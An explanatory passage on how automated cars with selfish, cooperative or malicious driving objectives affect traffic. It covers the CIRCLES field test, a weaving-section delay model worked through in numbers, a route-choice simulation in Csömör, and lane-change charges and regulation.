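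The policy used on the road could do little to respond to drivers who cut in. It received a signal showing whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres, but not the distance to it, because some car models did not provide that information. If a driver cut in, the car's ordinary cruise control restored the gap. The policy could choose only the speed setting and one of three gap settings, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds.

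Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues used these tracks to compare traffic at different distances behind the controlled cars, and found that vehicles close behind a controlled car travelled at steadier speeds and used less fuel than those farther back. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), another report from the test, describes how a single controlled car in one of four lanes reduced differences in speed among the vehicles around it.

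Neither result shows what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge for their own data. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, since the car made room by driving slowly. Jang and colleagues report field results for speed, acceleration and fuel use but do not count cut-ins, so it is unclear how much of the space that the controlled cars opened went to other drivers. The camera tracks could help answer this, although they average only 18 seconds each.

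### Staying or bypassing at a weaving section

A cooperative vehicle can lose its advantage to selfish drivers even if nobody cuts in ahead of it. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li model a weaving section with two main lanes. Vehicles from the entry ramp join the outer lane, and exiting vehicles from the inner lane cross it to leave. Drivers already in the outer lane who are continuing along the motorway can either stay and put up with the merging traffic or bypass it by moving to the inner lane, where they get in the way of the vehicles already there.

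Human drivers choose whichever option delays them less, so they settle at a user optimum, where both options cause the same delay. In the cases the researchers analyse, too many drivers bypass at that point. A central controller therefore directs the automated cars to stay in the outer lane, which minimises total delay given how the human drivers will respond.

But each automated car that stays in the outer lane makes it slightly more crowded, so a human driver who would have stayed now prefers to bypass. Suppose that 59 of 100 drivers stay when all are human. If 30 of the cars become automated and all 30 stay, only 29 of the 70 human drivers stay with them. The number of cars in each lane is the same as before, and so is the total delay. Human drivers can cancel out the effect of the automated cars in this way until no human drivers are left in the outer lane.

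Beyond that point, each additional automated car that stays reduces the number bypassing, and total delay falls until the best possible number of cars stay. In the researchers' numerical example, delay is constant until about 60 percent of the through vehicles in the outer lane are automated, falls until about 70 percent are, and is constant after that.

### The weaving model in numbers

Wang, He and Li fitted their cost formulas to 415 traffic simulations. Let x be the share of the outer lane's through vehicles that stay. Of the surrounding traffic, let r be the share entering from the ramp, e the share exiting from the inner lane, and s the share continuing in the inner lane. The costs are then

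cost of staying = 1.255x + 1.138e + r + x(e + r)

cost of bypassing = 2.384(1 − x) + s + (1 − x)(s + 3.094e)

These costs are relative and are not measured in seconds. The large coefficient of 3.094 reflects the conflict between cars moving into the inner lane and cars trying to leave it.

If r, e and s are each one third, the formulas become

cost of staying = 0.713 + 1.922x

cost of bypassing = 0.333 + 3.749(1 − x)

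The two are equal at x = 0.594, so at the selfish equilibrium 59.4 percent stay. With the researchers' formulas for the surrounding traffic included, the total cost is

total cost = 3.704 + 5.670 × (x − 0.625)²

The total is lowest when 62.5 percent stay. Automated cars don't reduce it until they make up 59.4 percent of the through vehicles, and they reduce it to its minimum at 62.5 percent.

The next table shows each group's delay at the two points, calculated from the same equations. At the optimum with 62.5 percent of cars automated, all the automated cars stay and all the human-driven cars bypass.

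| Group | Selfish equilibrium | Optimum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through vehicles that stay | 1.855 | 1.913 | +3.2% |
| Through vehicles that bypass | 1.855 | 1.740 | −6.2% |
| Vehicles already in the inner lane | 1.436 | 1.353 | −5.8% |
| Exiting vehicles | 2.273 | 2.300 | +1.2% |
| Entering vehicles | 1.855 | 1.913 | +3.2% |
| Total cost | 3.709 | 3.704 | −0.14% |

Cooperation raises costs for the automated cars by 3.2 percent and lowers them for human drivers in the same stream by 6.2 percent, so a buyer who knew this would prefer that other people own the cooperative cars. The total saving is tiny compared with the costs shifted between the two groups.

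The saving depends on the square of the difference between the selfish share and the best share, and that difference is only three percentage points here. With the same slopes and a difference of ten points, the saving would be about 1.5 percent.

### Light traffic and perfect adjustment

The model leaves out congestion. Its costs rise smoothly with traffic, and Wang, He and Li note that it may not capture queues. For the fitted formulas, they simulated 800 through vehicles an hour in the outer lane and 600 vehicles in the surrounding streams, far below what a motorway can carry. The figure of 0.14 percent is therefore a poor guide to rush-hour traffic. Near metastable flow, one badly timed bypass might start a queue and a capacity drop, and the harm from selfish driving should be largest there.

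The long flat stretch also depends on human drivers adjusting completely. In the model, they respond to the slightest advantage of one lane over the other until it disappears. A real driver passes through a weaving section in perhaps 20 seconds and cannot compare the two lanes that precisely. Some would probably stay in the outer lane out of habit, so a smaller automated fleet could reduce the delay a little. The model predicted the simulated drivers' choices with an average error of 1 to 2 percent under the original settings and up to 11 percent when speed limits changed, but the researchers did not test it on real drivers.

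When Wang, He and Li also gave vehicles different social value orientations, delay fell in steps, with a flat stretch for each type of vehicle. In one example with several types, improvement began at 75 percent automation instead of 65 percent.

Partly altruistic cars can still be useful. If every through vehicle in the worked example gave equal weight to its own cost and its marginal cost to all traffic, 61.5 percent would stay. That would achieve about 89 percent of the possible saving, but only if there were no selfish drivers.

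### Six group objectives in route choice

Selfish automated cars can also gain at the expense of human drivers. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* reports a simulation of one busy hour on the streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. At first, 1,200 simulated human drivers each chose between three routes and learned from experience for 1,000 days. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with automated cars that used reinforcement learning. The remaining human drivers' habits stayed fixed for the next 3,000 days, then both groups learned together for another 2,000.

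In each run, all the automated cars had the same objective, but each learned separately. The table shows how average travel times changed from before automation to the end of the experiment. A minus sign means shorter trips.

| Objective of the automated cars | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative: own time and that of other automated cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
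| Competitive: own time, and delay for human drivers | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social: own time and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: everyone's time | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious: delay for human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

With the first four objectives, the automated cars took over the best routes and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Total travel time still fell slightly, but this doesn't prove that selfishness is good for traffic, because replacing some human drivers with better-informed ones would help under many objectives. The automated cars could see which routes earlier drivers had chosen, while the simulated humans relied on memory and sometimes picked a slow route at random.

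The altruistic cars made traffic worse even though their reward was the average travel time of all drivers who set off within five minutes of them. The credit problem is the likely reason, since one car's route hardly affects that average. The cars' neural networks learned to predict the reward fairly accurately, but the reward improved only unsteadily. The result is therefore a failure of training and does not show what well-coordinated altruistic cars would do.

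The differences between the first four rows are too small to rank the objectives, since each figure is an average of only three runs. But giving half the weight to everyone's travel time barely helped human drivers.

The size of an automated fleet can change who benefits. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024) simulates a choice between two routes with a bottleneck. A small number of selfish automated cars shortened their own trips and lengthened those of human drivers. With a larger share, both groups gained, and the human drivers gained more. Malicious strategies could make traffic swing back and forth between the routes and delay everyone.

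### Charges for harmful lane changes

A charge for harmful lane changes, such as the one Ji and Levinson propose, would apply to both human drivers and automated cars. If the charge matched the delay a driver causes, nobody could gain by driving selfishly while others held back.

At the weaving model's optimum, bypassing costs 0.174 less than staying, which is why human drivers keep doing it. Even with no automated cars, a charge of 0.174 would remove this advantage and leave 62.5 percent of drivers in the outer lane. But drivers would pay about 12 times the total saving in charges. Even if the authorities returned the money to them, running the system could easily cost more than the 0.14 percent saved.

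Charges make more sense where one lane change can set off a queue, but that is also where the right amount is hardest to work out. The charge would have to be high when traffic is dense but still flowing, and low or even negative when a lane change fills an unused gap in a jam. A flat charge would discourage both harmful and useful lane changes, as flat penalties do in some learned policies. The system would also have to detect each lane change and estimate the delay it causes behind it. Automated cars could record their own lane changes, but charging only those cars would let human drivers exploit the difference.

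### Rules on driving objectives

A regulator could instead require automated cars to take account of other traffic. The effect of such a rule depends on whose selfishness causes the harm. In the weaving model, human drivers cause the harm, and automated cars that try to compensate have no effect until they are the majority.

If automated cars would otherwise make harmful lane changes, restraining them can help much earlier in their adoption. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested a limit on selfish lane changes and found that, with it, these changes remained beneficial even when more than half the vehicles made them. On this evidence, a rule against the most disruptive lane changes is more promising for a small fleet than a duty to minimise total delay.

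Such a rule also seems easier to enforce, because inspectors could test a policy in simulated traffic at several densities and measure how much it delays the vehicles behind it. Short, single-vehicle benchmarks such as nuPlan would be of little use for this. By contrast, inspectors cannot read an objective from the weights of a trained neural network, and the altruistic cars in Csömör show that a good objective can still produce bad driving.

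A ban on malicious objectives would be easy to justify but would probably achieve little, since malicious cars in Csömör delayed themselves far more than they delayed anyone else. The competitive objective is a more realistic concern, because competitive cars gained as much as selfish ones.

### Fleets that gain from their own restraint

A company that operates many vehicles bears part of the delay each one causes, because some of the vehicles behind it are also the company's. If the fleet is large enough, the company may benefit from avoiding lane changes that delay others, even without a charge or rule. Wang, He and Li conclude that altruistic cars can eventually benefit themselves as their share grows. However, their printed formula for an automated car's cost multiplies the average cost of all through vehicles by the automated share, so it does not measure the cost to a single car.

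If the fleet in the worked example follows the central controller's instructions and keeps 62.5 percent of the through vehicles in the outer lane, its average cost stays above the selfish level until it operates about 95 percent of the through vehicles. Below that share, too few of its own cars use the lower-cost bypass. Even at 100 percent, it gains only 0.3 percent.

A fleet that minimised only its own total cost would start to hold back slightly earlier, at about 90 percent. Below that level, most of the benefit goes to other people's cars. Few companies are likely to reach that share on an ordinary motorway, and two companies with 45 percent each would each have an incentive to let the other hold back. The threshold could be lower in congestion, where a lane change delays many more vehicles, but the model cannot show by how much.

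Passengers might also object if a company keeps its cars in the slow lane to improve the fleet's average while human drivers pass them. Some could switch to a competitor with a selfish policy.

No deployed fleet is publicly known to optimise for total traffic. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial systems mainly serve safety and driver comfort, not the efficiency of the transport system. The CIRCLES tests were meant to improve traffic as a whole, but they lasted only a week, and most of the cars then went back to their manufacturers. The California transport department, Caltrans, reports that smaller tests followed in the state in late 2023 and that researchers are still reviewing the data and revising the algorithm.
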